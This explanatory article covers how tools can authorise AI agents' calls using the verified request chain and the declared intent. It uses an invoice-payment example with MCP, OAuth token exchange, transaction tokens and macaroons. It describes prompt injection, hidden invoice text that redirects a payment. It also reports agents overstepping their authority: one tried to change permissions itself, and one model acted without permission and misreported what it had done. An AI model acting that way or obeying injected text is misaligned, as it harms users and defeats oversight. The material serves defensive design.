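# Authorising AI agents' tool calls from the whole request chain and its declared intent

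## What happens when an AI agent calls a tool, and who decides whether it may?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model picks the next step towards a goal and ordinary code carries it out. Unlike a chatbot, which produces text, an agent makes decisions as the model runs and acts on them in outside systems, according to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity. It acts through functions called tools, which may look up a record, send an email or pay a bill. Each use of a tool is a tool call.

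Authorisation is the decision whether a given call may go ahead. Usually the tool, or a gateway in front of it, decides by checking the credential of the program that contacted it. The alternative is to also check a verified record of the people and agents the request came through, and a record of what the request is meant to achieve.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created in public code repositories between November 2024 and February 2026, with a growing share that change something in the outside world. Its definition of a tool call includes reading as well as writing, so looking something up in the payroll file needs authorisation just as a payment does.

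### From a sentence to a payment

In a simple example, Mara is an accounts clerk whose employer lets her make payments of up to EUR 2,000. She asks the company's AI assistant to pay invoice 4471, for EUR 1,200, from the supplier Holm. A planning agent receives her request, works out the steps, and passes the payment to a payment agent. The payment agent has access to create_payment, a tool that moves money.

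Before the payment agent can use the tool, it needs a description of it. The program around the model, the client, asks the tool's server for a list. For each tool it gets back a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments the tool accepts. The client puts these in front of the model together with the task, and the model writes a structured call. In outline it looks like this:

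```json
{ "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "create_payment",
    "arguments": { "supplier": "Holm", "invoice": "4471",
                   "amount": 1200, "currency": "EUR" } } }
```

At this point the call is only text that the model produced. It has no effect until the client sends it to the server and the server runs it. Then EUR 1,200 leaves the company's account, the server returns a result, and the client passes it to the model, which picks the next step. If the server instead returns an error, for example because a date is badly formed or an amount is out of range, the model can change the arguments and try again.

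The message format above belongs to the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the protocol's software kits. Download counts overstate use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly, but South also found that MCP was more widely adopted than its rivals. Another protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), handles communication between agents. In Mara's case, A2A could carry the hand-over from the planning agent to the payment agent, and MCP could carry the payment agent's call to create_payment.

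Since the MCP version of 28 July 2026, each call has been a self-contained request. When it published the release candidate, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project explained that under the previous version, a client calling a remote server first opened a session, and its later calls carried that session's identifier. The new version has no protocol-level session, so a server has to judge a call by what arrives with it or what it can look up from that. Besides the call itself, the client must send its own name and version, the protocol version and a list of its capabilities. These details describe software, so Mara can appear only in the credential sent with the request or in some further record.

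### Who is asking, and what they may do

In security engineering, a principal is any person, organisation, agent or service whose identity and authority matter to a decision. Surapani and colleagues sort the principals of an agent system into five layers: the human user, the organisation that runs the agent, the agent that plans, the agents it hands work to, and the tool. In Mara's case, these are Mara, her employer, the planning agent, the payment agent and create_payment.

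Mara's employer sets the limits but doesn't handle this request. The request chain, meaning the ordered principals through which a request passed, therefore runs from Mara to the planning agent to the payment agent, and then to the tool. The payment agent is the last hop, the program that contacts the tool directly. Each hand-over should involve a delegation, in which one principal authorises another to act for it within stated limits.

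Authentication establishes who a principal is, while authorisation determines whether it may do what it asks to do. Confirming that a request comes from the payment agent, for example, doesn't establish whether the payment should be allowed. For South, the full question is whether this agent may take this action on behalf of this person at this time. Authentication establishes only the identities of the agent software and the person behind it, and each needs its own proof.

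Software usually offers such proof in a token, a signed data record that a caller presents to show who it is or what it may do. Each named statement in the token, such as the holder's identity or the expiry time, is called a claim. The signature is a value that the issuer computes from the record with a secret key. The recipient usually checks it with a matching public key, and the check fails if anyone has changed the record. The scope of a token is the set of operations it permits. The payment agent's token identifies the agent as its holder and permits payments of up to EUR 50,000, because the agent works for the whole finance department, where some people handle far larger bills than Mara does.

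Authorising a tool call takes two pieces of software. A policy engine evaluates written rules against the facts of a request and returns a decision. An enforcement point intercepts the call, sends the request to the policy engine and enforces the decision, so it must be placed where no call can bypass it. Surapani and colleagues want a fresh decision for every call, following an old computer security principle called complete mediation, instead of one broad credential that an agent receives at the start and uses throughout. They say a full description of a call includes the chain of principals, the operation, its target, the arguments, the delegated scope, the time or session, and evidence of where the content behind the request came from. The structured call above supplies only the operation, target and arguments.

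Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the MCP specification that covers tool calls, requires servers to "implement proper access controls" but leaves most of the design to whoever builds the server. It recommends, but does not require, that a human with the power to refuse a call always be in the loop.

The recommendation also gets harder to follow as agents multiply. South expects users to face thousands of such prompts and to start approving them by reflex. Mara can easily confirm the Holm payment, but she is less likely to read the two-hundredth prompt of the week carefully. Vivek Vuppala, who builds AI products for companies, warns in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn't give an AI agent unlimited authority* that a confirmation proves nothing if the agent can press its own approve button. For risky actions he would ask for something an agent cannot produce, such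 as a fingerprint or a tap on a physical key.

### Why the check sits outside the model

When a clerk fills in a payment form and presses a button, the program behind the button does one known thing, and the click is a clear record of what she wanted. An agent gets a goal, often loosely stated (South gives the example of a scanned invoice with a spoken command), and has to work out from it both what to do and how far its authority goes. This makes it a problem to write the payment rules into the model's instructions and rely on the model to keep them, although that would be simpler.

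*Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI*, an essay on access rules for agents, argues that nobody can sensibly approve an agent's steps in advance, because the agent plans, retries when something blocks it and then plans again. Each proposed step therefore goes to an enforcement point before the agent takes it. The essay also argues that the model should not decide whether a step is allowed. An access rule has to give the same answer to the same facts every time and leave a trail that an auditor can follow, and a language model guarantees neither because it produces its answers by probability.

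Vuppala's team ran into the problem while testing an assistant that could file requests for access to company data. A tester mentioned that the owner of a dashboard was out and that the deadline was the next day. Within seconds, the assistant skipped the request form and tried the function that changes permissions, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do that. This is one team's anecdote, but the mechanism is clear enough. A system built to get past obstacles will sometimes treat a missing permission as another obstacle.

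The largest developers have met the same behaviour. In September 2026 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization", according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*. (Her "scope" is the extent of the task, which is looser than the scope of a token.) Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprint of the original Wall Street Journal story, reports that in internal tests the model would go ahead without asking the user for permission, and sometimes used external tools and services even where that might be unsafe. It was also less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had and had not taken, which is a problem for any arrangement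 that relies on an agent's own account of its authority.

Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps strictly within its task may also give up as soon as the task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had become less prone to giving up but fell short on staying within scope. Reuters gives no failure rate, so it is hard to judge how far short. In November, OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg reported in *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). Models may well get better at keeping within their tasks. But Bloomberg also reported that OpenAI had resumed training its most capable systems only after cutting off their internet access, which is a blunt barrier outside the model. The owner of a payment tool has even more reason to want such a barrier, because they usually can't see how the model calling it was trained or tested.

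Even a model that never misbehaved on its own could be misled by prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions in content that an agent reads and the agent follows them. Suppose the PDF of Holm's invoice includes a line, in white type on a white page, stating that the amount due is now EUR 12,000, payable to an account it lists. The model reads Mara's request and the invoice as one sequence of text and cannot reliably tell instructions from the contents of a document. Surapani and colleagues class prompt injection as a way round authorisation more than a flaw in the model, because the agent acts on an outsider's text with the user's authority.

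A policy engine that works from fixed rules compares a payment's amount and payee with those rules, and no wording in a PDF invoice can change that. It can only compare the facts it receives, though. A rule that included Mara's EUR 2,000 limit would stop the EUR 12,000 payment, but not a fraudulent one that left the amount at EUR 1,200 and changed only the account.

A refusal need not end the task. *Why Authorization Is the Hard Problem in Agentic AI* describes a loop in which the denial goes back to the agent, which can then try another approach or turn to a person with more authority. This is useful but slightly alarming in light of Vuppala's test, because the agent may find an approach that nobody thought to guard. Vuppala therefore wants the refusal to come from the application that holds the permission, so that the same call fails whatever prompted it.

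Suppose the policy engine checks the Holm payment at that point, using only the payment agent's token. The signature is valid, the token has not expired, and EUR 1,200 is well under EUR 50,000. The engine correctly allows the payment, but it has no information about who started the request, so it does not consider Mara's own limit. This is how a program with ample authority becomes a confused deputy, led to use that authority for someone who lacks it. The engine also has no declared intent, a record of what the request is meant to achieve, so the same token would have authorised a payment of EUR 1,200 to any payee for any reason, not just for invoice 4471.

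## Why is checking only the last caller not enough?

The policy engine's answer on the Holm payment happened to be right, because Mara may pay EUR 1,200. Now suppose Jon, an intern at the same company, types the same sentence into the same assistant. Jon has good reason to use the assistant, to ask about old invoices, but he has no payment rights. The planning agent works out the same steps, the payment agent makes the same call with the same token, and the engine receives the same facts. It has to give the same answer, so the company pays EUR 1,200 that Jon had no right to authorise.

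Nobody stole a password or forged anything. The failure follows from three ordinary facts:

1. The tool sees only the payment agent's credential.
2. The agent's limit of EUR 50,000, set for the whole finance department, is more than most of its users may pay themselves.
3. The payment agent acts on the requests that reach it.

Anyone who can steer the agent can therefore use the authority it has beyond their own. For Mara, that is an extra EUR 48,000 on a single payment, and for Jon it is the full EUR 50,000.

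One could reply that the assistant should have turned Jon away. An essay on delegation between agents, from the technology publisher O'Reilly, gives an example in which a payer asks a bookkeeping agent to make a payment, and the bookkeeping agent asks a banking agent to carry it out. The bookkeeping agent only needs to check that the request came from an authorised payer, and the banking agent only needs to check that it came from an authorised bookkeeper. On this view, no program needs the whole chain if each one checks its own caller.

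This is correct but incomplete, because it makes the payment depend on a check that the payment tool's owner can't observe. If that check is missing where Jon enters his request, an unauthorised payment can go through, and no one can tell from the later call that the check was missing. The essay also concedes that current agent software makes the pattern hard to enforce.

### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

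The problem is much older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) gave it its name and tells a "nearly true story" from around 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form a computer can run, in a directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which language features people used and wrote them to a file called STAT in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a licence to write to files in SYSX, its home directory.

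The company's billing records were in the same directory, in a file called BILL. A user learned the file's name and told the compiler to write its debugging output there. The operating system checked the compiler, found that it had the licence, and let it overwrite the billing records.

Hardy considers the obvious fixes and finds a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in SYSX, but some users might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could refuse BILL by name, but BILL was not the only sensitive file, and somebody would have to update the compiler for each new one. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct until somebody gave the compiler a licence for an unrelated purpose. The same could easily happen with the payment agent. If the finance department raises its limit, Jon's loophole gets bigger even though nobody has changed the assistant.

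Hardy says the compiler "serves two masters". It had authority from both the user who ran it and its licence, but no way to specify which to use for a particular file. Tymshare first added a command to "switch hats", which let the compiler try to open a file on the user's authority alone. A request to overwrite BILL would then fail. But some applications soon needed more than two hats, and authority over things other than files needed further mechanisms. When Hardy last wrote down the conditions for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

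Hardy's user gave the compiler an explicit command, but Surapani and colleagues point out that an AI agent can receive the misleading request through prompt injection. In their example, a user asks only for a summary of the invoices in an inbox, and one of the messages contains text asking for a payment. The planning agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without the read-only limit, and the payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

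Checking the chain stops Jon, but it would not stop the planted request if the user were Mara, because she is allowed to make payments. To stop that request, the tool must also receive the limits of the task.

### How the chain gets lost

Several common practices hide the people behind a request. One is the shared service account, a login that belongs to software instead of a person. O'Reilly's essay points out that when three agents use the same account, their actions look identical in the logs. A static API key, a fixed password for a program, has the same weakness because it proves only that the caller has the key.

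Passing one broad token from agent to agent also loses the chain. If Mara's own token travels with her request, create_payment receives her identity but no information about the agents in between, so the call looks as if she had made it herself. Each of those agents can also do everything her token permits.

A server can also store an authorisation it got for one caller and reuse it for the next. In *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile*, Huang, Dai and colleagues (2026) called the result caller identity confusion and measured it in the code of 6,137 publicly available MCP servers. Their software traces the code from the point where an incoming tool call starts execution to sensitive operations, such as running a command or reading a file, and looks for a check that applies to that particular call. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the software starts the server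 and sends it calls to see whether they succeed.

The researchers flagged 2,846 servers, or 46.4%. Their breakdown by popularity adds up to 1,279 servers with no check, 242 that check once and reuse the result, and 1,639 whose checks rely on stored state or cover only some calls, though these groups overlap. The simplest form of the problem, where one stored authorisation serves every caller, is the rarest of the three, although the paper's abstract puts it first.

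In a test on 100 randomly chosen projects, the software found 92.3% of the authorisation logic in the Python projects and 90.1% in the JavaScript and TypeScript ones, with false positive rates below 5%. Errors of that size would probably change the headline figure by only a few points. The breakdown creates more uncertainty, because it lists 2,554 servers as secure and leaves 737 that are neither secure nor flagged. Excluding those 737, the flagged share is closer to 53%.

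A flag means that a server's code lacks a proper check. To exploit this, an attacker must also be able to reach the server, and few strangers can reach one that a developer runs on a laptop, closed to the network. About 85% of the sample had 50 or fewer stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, so most of these servers probably have few users. But the popular servers did no better. The researchers classed only about a third of those with more than 1,000 stars as secure, though this group is small.

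The stored kind appears in two of their cases, a server for the workplace chat service Slack and another that reports Amazon cloud costs. Each server logs in once, at the start, with a powerful credential and uses it for every call, whoever makes it. Anyone who can reach the Slack server can read and post messages through its account, and Slack cannot distinguish those messages from legitimate ones.

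Huang and colleagues use "caller" to mean the program that contacts the server. A server that passed their test would recognise the payment agent but still pay for Jon. They therefore counted servers that don't reliably check even the last hop, and didn't measure how many check any earlier hop. Their finding also weakens the idea that each program can rely on the one before it to have checked its own caller. They suggest tying every authorisation to the client's identity and to a session opened at the start. MCP has since dropped its protocol-level session, so developers would now have to replace the session with something that each call carries.

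### Speaking for someone and quoting someone

Researchers had worked out how to reason about such chains by the early 1990s. *Authentication in Distributed Systems* (Lampson, Abadi and colleagues, 1992) starts with a user who logs in to a workstation and runs a program that sends a request to a server on another machine. The server may trust the user more than it trusts the workstation, so it might want to treat a request from "Abadi working through a remote machine" differently from one directly from Abadi.

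Their logic has two relations that a last-hop check treats as the same. "A speaks for B", written A ⇒ B, means that if A makes a statement, we can proceed as though B had made it. A member of a group can speak for the group, and a user's encryption key can speak for the user. "A quoting B", written A | B, means only that A says that B says something. A may be mistaken or lying, so this doesn't prove that B said it.

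When create_payment looks only at the payment agent's token, it in effect treats the agent as speaking for the finance department. Jon's sentence goes in at one end, and a request from the department comes out at the other. If the agents quoted instead, the tool would receive something like this:

```text
payment agent | planning agent | Jon  says  "pay invoice 4471"
```

That preserves the route, but the payment agent is the only source for every name to its right. Jon could start his request with "Mara has asked me to get this paid", and the agents might accept this claim and pass on Mara's name.

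Lampson and colleagues therefore add "B for A", meaning B acting on A's behalf, which requires a step from each of them:

```text
A says      ( B | A  ⇒  B for A )
B | A says  ( B | A  ⇒  B for A )
```

Let A be Mara and B the payment agent, leaving out the planning agent for simplicity. In the first line, Mara grants the agent the right to act for her when it quotes her. In the second, the agent accepts that right, so it can't act for her by accident. The tool can then treat a request in which the agent quotes Mara as coming from "payment agent for Mara".

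The access list can permit "payment agent for Mara" to pay up to EUR 2,000 and have no entry for "payment agent for Jon". Jon can make a grant as easily as Mara can, but his would not authorise a payment. The paper suggests that grants expire after about 30 minutes. The agent then has to ask again, so Mara can withdraw her authority by not renewing the grant.

*Authentication in the Taos Operating System* (Wobber, Abadi and colleagues, 1994) describes a working system that used the rules of such a logic to check credentials, including delegations, and was fast enough for a substantial group of users.

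### What Java did with a chain of callers

The programming language Java had a similar problem in the 1990s, when web browsers began to run small programs from strangers. A stranger's program could call a trusted part of the browser, which could open files on the user's computer. If the browser had checked only the last caller, it would have found its own trusted code and opened the file.

Java's answer was stack inspection, which Wallach and Felten (1998), in *Understanding Java Stack Inspection*, describe and analyse. While a program runs, the computer keeps a call stack, a list with one entry, or frame, for every procedure that has started and not yet finished. Java labelled each frame with whoever was responsible for its code. Before a dangerous operation, it went through the frames from the newest to the oldest:

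- If it reached a frame whose owner lacked the right to the operation, or one that had switched the privilege off, it refused.
- If it reached a frame that had the right and had explicitly switched the privilege on, it allowed the operation and stopped looking.
- If it reached the end without finding either, Netscape's version refused, while Sun's and Microsoft's allowed the operation.

The search through the call chain stops at the first frame that takes responsibility, although people often describe it as checking every caller. It stops there because trusted code sometimes has to do something for a user that the user may not do directly. Hardy's compiler had to write to STAT no matter who ran it. A rule requiring everyone in the chain to have that right would have protected the billing records, but it would also have stopped the compiler from recording its statistics. Any policy that checks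 the whole chain has to allow for such cases.

For the Holm payment, stack inspection would start with the payment agent, which has the right to pay, and work back to Jon, who doesn't. It would refuse the payment unless one of the agents had enabled the privilege. A careless developer could make the payment agent do that for every request, which would let Jon pay invoices again.

Wallach and Felten also translated the procedure into the logic of quoting. Each frame passes on what the frames before it have authorised, so an authorisation for a resource T reaches the check in this form:

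```text
F1 | F2 | ... | Fk  says  "access to T is OK"
```

Here Fk is the frame that switched the privilege on, and the others are the frames that came after it. The system allows access if all these frames have a right to T. The researchers proved that whenever this procedure allows access, the logic contains a proof that the access is justified. They believed the converse but didn't prove it, so the procedure might refuse legitimate access, though it would never wrongly allow access.

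Java could rely on its stack because one piece of software kept it and the programs being checked couldn't alter it. AI agents, however, may run on different machines with different owners. Wallach and Felten sketch how to extend the method to calls between machines, with each machine sending its part of the chain under its own cryptographic key. The receiver then relies on the chain only as far as it trusts the sender. A sender that falsifies the chain gets no more than it could by asking in its own name. This offers little protection with the payment agent, which can get EUR 50,000 by asking in its own name.

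### Would a narrower token make the chain unnecessary?

Hardy wanted to prevent the billing file problem by removing the compiler's excess authority, rather than by telling the operating system more about who was calling. He proposed using capabilities, which are references that both identify a thing and authorise their holder to use it. The compiler would have one capability for STAT, and the user would supply another for the debugging file. To overwrite BILL, the user would need a capability for BILL, and the compiler would have no general authority for anyone to exploit.

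Mara's payment could work the same way. The company's accounts system checks her rights and issues an unforgeable token that is good for one payment of EUR 1,200 to Holm's usual account, for invoice 4471. The token passes through the planning agent to the payment agent, which has no payment rights of its own. The payment tool checks that the token is genuine and unused, and needs no information about Mara. Jon can't get such a token, so he can't make the payment through the agent. An instruction hidden in the invoice to pay EUR 12,000 also fails, because the token covers only EUR 1,200.

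This is a serious objection to checking the chain at all. Surapani and colleagues accept that the confused deputy problem cannot arise if no program has ambient authority, meaning authority it can use without pointing to a particular grant. Hardy, who was an architect at a company that built capability systems, adds that its systems usually turned out smaller than comparable ones built on access lists, and performed very well. Wallach, Balfanz and colleagues compared capabilities with stack inspection and a third method for Java in 1997. They considered all three equally secure in theory and thought the choice depended on practical details. There is less evidence for AI agents, because Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that avoids ambient authority all the way from the user to the tool.

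A capability is enough if somebody can specify the action before the agents start, the issuer checks the person asking, and nobody will later need to know which route the request took. The Holm payment comes close to meeting these conditions. "Pay whatever is due this week" doesn't, because nobody knows which invoices are due until an agent has read them. The company could issue a broad token, but that brings back some of the spare authority, just as a capability for a whole email service does in Surapani and colleagues' example. Or the agent could request a new token for each invoice, but the issuer would have to decide each time whether Mara may have it, so somebody would still have to check who is asking, only at an earlier step.

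Even a narrow capability leaves gaps, including in accountability. If an auditor asks in six months who ordered the payment, a bare token shows only that someone with the power to grant the token did so. The issuer's log may show that the token went to Mara, but not which agents handled it afterwards. Some token formats, such as macaroons, can record restrictions added along the way, and a design that also identifies who added them is recording the request chain in another form.

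A company may also restrict who can take part, for example by barring agents run by outside firms from handling payments. A bare capability works for anyone who has it, so a barred agent that received one could use it. The access lists of Lampson and colleagues can express such a rule, because an entry can require a request to come from a certain person and through certain machines that run approved programs.

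The user's own rights can also change. If Mara moves to the marketing department at noon, a token issued at nine still works until it expires or somebody cancels it. If the request identifies her as the user behind it, the tool can check what she may do now, as long as it can reach an up-to-date record. This hardly matters for a single payment with a ten-minute token, but it matters much more for an agent that spends a week processing invoices.

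The capability argument is a good reason to take away the payment agent's EUR 50,000 token, but a weaker reason to withhold Mara's identity from the tool. A company can replace the token with a narrow grant that also identifies the people and agents it came through. The tool must then verify that the payment agent did not make up that chain.

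## How can a tool verify who stands behind a request?

If the payment agent only names Mara and the planning agent in its call, it is quoting them, as Lampson and colleagues use the term. To verify the chain, the tool needs a signature that the payment agent can't produce by itself. In current designs, a central service signs a new token at every hop, the token contains a list of the hops so far, or each agent adds its own restriction to the token before passing it on.

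Many of these designs build on OAuth, a widely used framework that lets people give a program access to their accounts without sharing their password. An authorisation server identifies the user and issues an access token, which the program presents to the service it calls.

### Why the base standard leaves out the agents in between

An agent that receives such a token often needs a different one for the next service. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) sets out how to exchange one for the other. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published it as RFC 8693 in January 2020. The agent sends the authorisation server a subject token, which identifies the person the request is for. It can add an actor token, which identifies the program that will act. The server checks what it receives and, if its policy allows, issues a new token.

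If the program sends only a subject token, the result is impersonation. The new token identifies Mara alone, and the payment tool can't distinguish the agent from her. Delegation needs both tokens, and the new one then identifies Mara and the agent separately. Once the planning agent has handed the Holm payment over, the contents of the payment agent's token might look like this:

```json
{ "iss": "company-login",
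  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "exp": 1795608600,
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": { "sub": "payment-agent",
           "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" } } }
```

The top-level "sub" is the person behind the request. The outer "act" (actor) claim identifies the program acting now, and the "act" claim nested inside it identifies the program that acted before. Another hand-over would add a new outer "act" claim. "iss" is the server that issued the token, "aud" is the service it is for, and "exp" is its expiry time. The server signs the whole record, so the payment agent can't replace Jon's name with Mara's.

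The token therefore contains the full request chain, but section 4.1 of the standard requires the tool to base access decisions only on the top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors "are informational only and are not to be considered in access control decisions".

This is last-hop checking of agents, and the standard prescribes it. It is still better than checking the payment agent's own credential, because the top-level claims include the user's name. If Jon makes the request, "sub" contains his name and the tool can refuse to pay. But suppose the company bars outside firms' agents from handling payments, and such an agent did the planning. A tool that follows the standard can log that agent's name but can't refuse the payment on that basis.

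Jones and colleagues give no reason for the rule in that passage. A likely reason is that the inner names have no agreed meaning, because the standard doesn't specify whom the parties should trust. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, point out that the standard allows nested actors but has no common rules for building, extending or checking the chain. Their document is an Internet-Draft dated 15 June 2026. Internet-Drafts are working documents that expire within six months, and none of those discussed here is a finished standard.

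Jones and colleagues offer one control over who joins the chain. A "may_act" claim in Mara's token can identify a program that may act for her, and the authorisation server can check this claim before issuing the next token. The claim resembles the grant that Lampson and colleagues required from the user, but it is optional and controls the token exchange, not the payment.

The exchange also links the new token only loosely to the old one. If the company cancels Mara's original token at noon, the payment agent's token may keep working until it expires, unless the company has built a way to pass the cancellation on.

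### A central service that issues a new token at each hop

One way to make the chain reliable is to let a single service write it. *Transaction Tokens* (Kasselman, draft of 30 July 2026) describes tokens that carry the identity of the user and of the programs involved through all the calls that one request sets off. The tokens work within a trust domain, a group of systems under a common security policy, such as those of Mara's employer. *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (Raut, draft of October 2026) adds an "agentic_ctx" claim for agents.

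Each trust domain has one transaction token service, and only that service signs the tokens. The Holm payment would go like this:

1. Mara logs in, and the planning agent gets an access token that identifies her as the user and the agent as the actor.
2. The planning agent calls the company's gateway with this token. The gateway forwards it to the token service, along with a credential of its own.
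3. The service checks the access token, looks up whether the caller is a registered agent, and issues a transaction token with a hop count of 1.
4. The payment agent receives that token with the job. Before it calls create_payment, it sends the token back to the service and asks for a replacement.
5. The service authenticates the payment agent and issues the replacement. It keeps Mara's name and the transaction number, enters the payment agent as the nearest agent, and raises the hop count to 2. It may narrow the scope but not widen it.
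6. The payment tool checks the service's signature and applies its rules to the contents.

The relevant part of the final token would be:

```json
{ "txn": "7f3a-4471",
  "sub": "mara",
  "scope": "payments.create",
  "act": { "sub": "planning-agent" },
  "agentic_ctx": {
    "originator":      { "id": "planning-agent" },
    "proximate_agent": { "id": "payment-agent" },
    "chain_metadata":  { "hop_count": 2 } } }
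```

No agent writes any of these names. Jon can still type "Mara has asked me to get this paid", but "sub" will contain his name because he is the one who logged in. This is convenient for the payment tool's owner because the tool needs only the service's public key to check any chain. But anyone who takes over the service can invent any chain. Raut adds that the service may rely on a register of agents, so an attacker who can edit the register can make an untrustworthy agent look trustworthy.

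But the token doesn't give the tool the whole chain. Suppose a third agent checks invoices for duplicates between the planning and payment steps. The agentic_ctx claim would then contain a hop count of 3 and the names of only the first and last agents. Raut leaves the full path to the service's log, from which an investigator can reconstruct it later. Another claim collects the identifiers of the programs that requested each token, but Raut directs tools to base decisions about the chain on the agentic_ctx fields. The draft would need an addition to support a rule such as "no payment that passed through agent X".

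To make up for this, the service can record the lowest assurance level of any agent in the chain. If an outside agent rated "low" passes a request to an internal one rated "high", the token stays at "low". The payment tool could require "medium" without recognising every agent. This field is optional too, and each company has to define its own levels.

The hop count can also be too low, because an agent that passes on the token it received, without asking for a replacement, doesn't appear in the record. Raut requires agents to replace the token only where a company bases decisions on the count or the assurance level, and warns that elsewhere the count is a minimum.

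A developer could also misread the "act" claim. Under the base standard, its outermost entry is the agent acting now, whereas in Raut's draft it remains the agent that obtained the original access token. A payment tool written for the base standard would mistake the planning agent for its caller if it received a token that followed Raut's draft. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, a draft of 30 April 2026, notes that existing specifications lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across token types.

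Raut requires the code that requests tokens to sit outside the language model, which must not be able to call it or skip it. No token may appear in the text the model reads or writes. Otherwise, a line hidden in Holm's PDF could cause the model to fetch a more powerful token or print the one it has. Any design in which agents handle credentials would benefit from the same separation.

A transaction token is valid only within one trust domain. *Transaction Token Authorization Grant Profile for OAuth Identity and Authorization Chaining* (O'Dell, draft of 6 July 2026) proposes a way to exchange the token at the domain's boundary for a grant that another domain can accept.

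### A list of hops in the token

Prasad and colleagues keep the base standard's nested "act" entries and add the missing rules for them. An agent joins the list when it uses a token to act towards the next program, not when it merely receives one. The payment agent is therefore listed once it obtains a token for create_payment, but create_payment itself is not.

The draft offers two levels of evidence. In a "declared" chain, only the authorisation server attests to the list and the agents sign nothing, so the tool's owner must trust the server for every name, much as with transaction tokens. In a "verified" chain, each agent also signs a proof of its own step. The token then carries a running value that the server computes from the steps so far, which ties each step to the one before it.

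If somebody at the company wanted to remove the planning agent from the history, a declared chain would let whoever controls the server issue a token without it. With a verified chain, the payment agent's signed proof would no longer match the altered history, and the server's operator couldn't forge a new proof without the payment agent's key. An auditor can detect the mismatch only if somebody has kept the proofs.

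A token can disclose the whole chain, a selection from it, or just the current agent. Prasad and colleagues warn that a tool can't base decisions on the chain unless the token discloses the part the tool needs. They use a bank's pipeline for wire payments as their example of disclosing only the current agent, so the owner of a payment tool who wants to check the chain may have to insist on fuller disclosure.

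Nagabhushanaradhya (2025), in *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0*, proposes a flat list instead. This single-author proposal of September 2025 would extend OpenID Connect, the login system that many services run on top of OAuth. Its "delegation_chain" claim has one entry for each hand-over, in order of time:

```json
"delegation_chain": [
  { "iss": "company-login",
    "sub": "mara", "aud": "planning-agent",
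    "delegated_at": 1795608000,
    "scope": "invoices.read payments.create",
    "constraints": { "max_eur": 2000 } },
  { "iss": "company-login",
    "sub": "planning-agent", "aud": "payment-agent",
    "delegated_at": 1795608004,
    "scope": "payments.create" } ]
```

In each entry "sub" is the principal that delegates and "aud" is the one that receives the authority. Nagabhushanaradhya gives seven rules for validating the list, which make a useful checklist for any design that records hops:

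| Check | In the Holm payment |
|---|---|
| 1. The steps are in order of time | Mara's hand-over comes four seconds before the planning agent's |
| 2. The tool's owner trusts the issuer of each step | The company's login server issued both |
| 3. Whoever receives authority in one step delegates it in the next | The planning agent receives it from Mara and passes it to the payment agent |
| 4. The scope of each step lies within the delegator's own | The second step drops the right to read invoices and adds nothing |
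| 5. The request respects all constraints | EUR 1,200 is below the EUR 2,000 in the first step |
| 6. Signatures on individual steps are valid, if there are any | There are none here |
| 7. The chain satisfies local policy, such as a maximum length | It has two steps, and the company allows three |

The fifth check matters most for a payment. A scope such as "payments.create" is a label that doesn't limit the amount, so Mara's EUR 2,000 limit has to go into the constraints. If the planning agent's step had its own limit of EUR 50,000, the tool would have to apply both limits, and the lower one would cap the payment. If a developer read only the latest entry, Jon could use a new form of his loophole.

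The fourth check needs information from outside the list. Mara's step shows what authority she delegated, but to find out whether she had that authority herself, the tool must trust the login server or ask someone.

The sixth rule applies only "if steps are individually signed", so a list without those signatures is only as trustworthy as the server that signed the token. The rules also don't compare the last recipient in the list with the program making the call. A tool should check that they match, because a valid chain ending with the payment agent proves little if another program presents it. The chain is also an optional claim. Nagabhushanaradhya requires only the name of the most recent delegator, which here would be the planning agent.

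### Tokens that agents narrow themselves

Suppose the planning agent has a token for payments of up to EUR 2,000 and should give the payment agent only enough authority to pay invoice 4471. With OAuth, it has to request a narrower token from a server. Some other formats let the holder of a token narrow it without contacting anyone, which security engineers call attenuation. Each delegation may reduce the authority passed on but must never increase it.

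Macaroons, a token format from 2014, do it with a function called HMAC, which computes a short value from a text and a secret key. Nobody can compute the value without the key, or work back from the value to the key. Each value serves as the key for the next:

```text
s0 = HMAC( K,  "payments for Mara" )
s1 = HMAC( s0, "at most EUR 2,000" )
s2 = HMAC( s1, "invoice 4471 only" )
```

The accounts system has the secret key K. It computes s0 and s1 and gives the planning agent the first two texts and s1. The planning agent adds the third text, computes s2 and passes on the three texts with s2, keeping s1 to itself. The payment tool, which also has K, recomputes s2 and compares the result with the one it received. The payment agent can add another restriction as a fourth text in the same way. It can't remove the third text, because it would need s1, which it can't get from s2.

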